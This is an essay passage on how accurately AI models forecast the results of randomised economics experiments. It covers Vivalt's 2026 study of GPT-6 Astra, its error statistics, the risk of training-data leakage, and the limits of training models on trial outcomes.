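In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before their studies and asked them to forecast the size of each effect. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all about randomised experiments. For the newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, she used only the 862 questions from 21 papers whose results came out in May 2026 or later.

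Half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, and the average error was 0.098. For a yes-or-no outcome that half of people achieve, those errors are about 2.7 and 4.9 percentage points. The average error is fairly large compared with Riverside's employment gain of 6.4 points. But Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, lower than the 0.035 from predicting the average effect in the other papers and the 0.040 from always predicting no effect. Some of Astra's error comes from chance in the experiments. On the questions for which Vivalt could remove that part, its mean squared error was 0.0145.

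Forecasts this accurate would be useful but far from decisive for choosing between two programmes. If one programme is better by 0.1 standard deviations, and the forecast errors are independent and follow a bell curve, I estimate roughly that the forecasts would pick the better one 72% of the time. Repeating the forecast wouldn't average these errors away, just as repeated runs don't remove a simulator's consistent errors.

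The main risk in all these tests is that the results were in the model's training data. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4 remained accurate on unpublished studies that it couldn't have been trained on. Vivalt excluded studies with any public findings before the test period and asked the models to flag results they recalled. The models flagged none in her sample, though they did flag some in papers she had already excluded. Much of the total error comes from a few badly predicted papers, so removing a few leaked ones wouldn't change it much.

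Direct tests of a model's memory can miss knowledge that would improve its forecasts. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reported recalling 14 of 180 papers, but none of the effect sizes it gave for them was within 0.20 standard deviations of the published figure. This suggests it hadn't memorised the numbers, but it might still have remembered which treatments worked, which would be enough to improve a forecast.

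The models in Vivalt's test had no special training on trial results. Developers could train models to forecast newly published effects, using something like the Brier score as the reward, but her search for usable studies from 2026 found only 39 papers, while the forecasting systems were trained on thousands of separate events. Developers could use many more trials if they started from models with earlier training cut-offs, because older results would then be new to the model. Few trials randomly assign people to a career change, such as leaving teaching for engineering, and the forecasts would still cover only the choices that researchers test and the period they follow.

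A model may forecast most trials accurately by relying on common beliefs, because most results aren't very surprising. The infant peanut trial and the trial of heart-rhythm drugs mattered because they contradicted common practice, and a model trained on earlier trial results might not have predicted either one. But medicine has had hundreds of such reversals, so the model could at least have learned how often trials overturn advice that rests only on expert agreement, and been less confident in the advice about peanuts.
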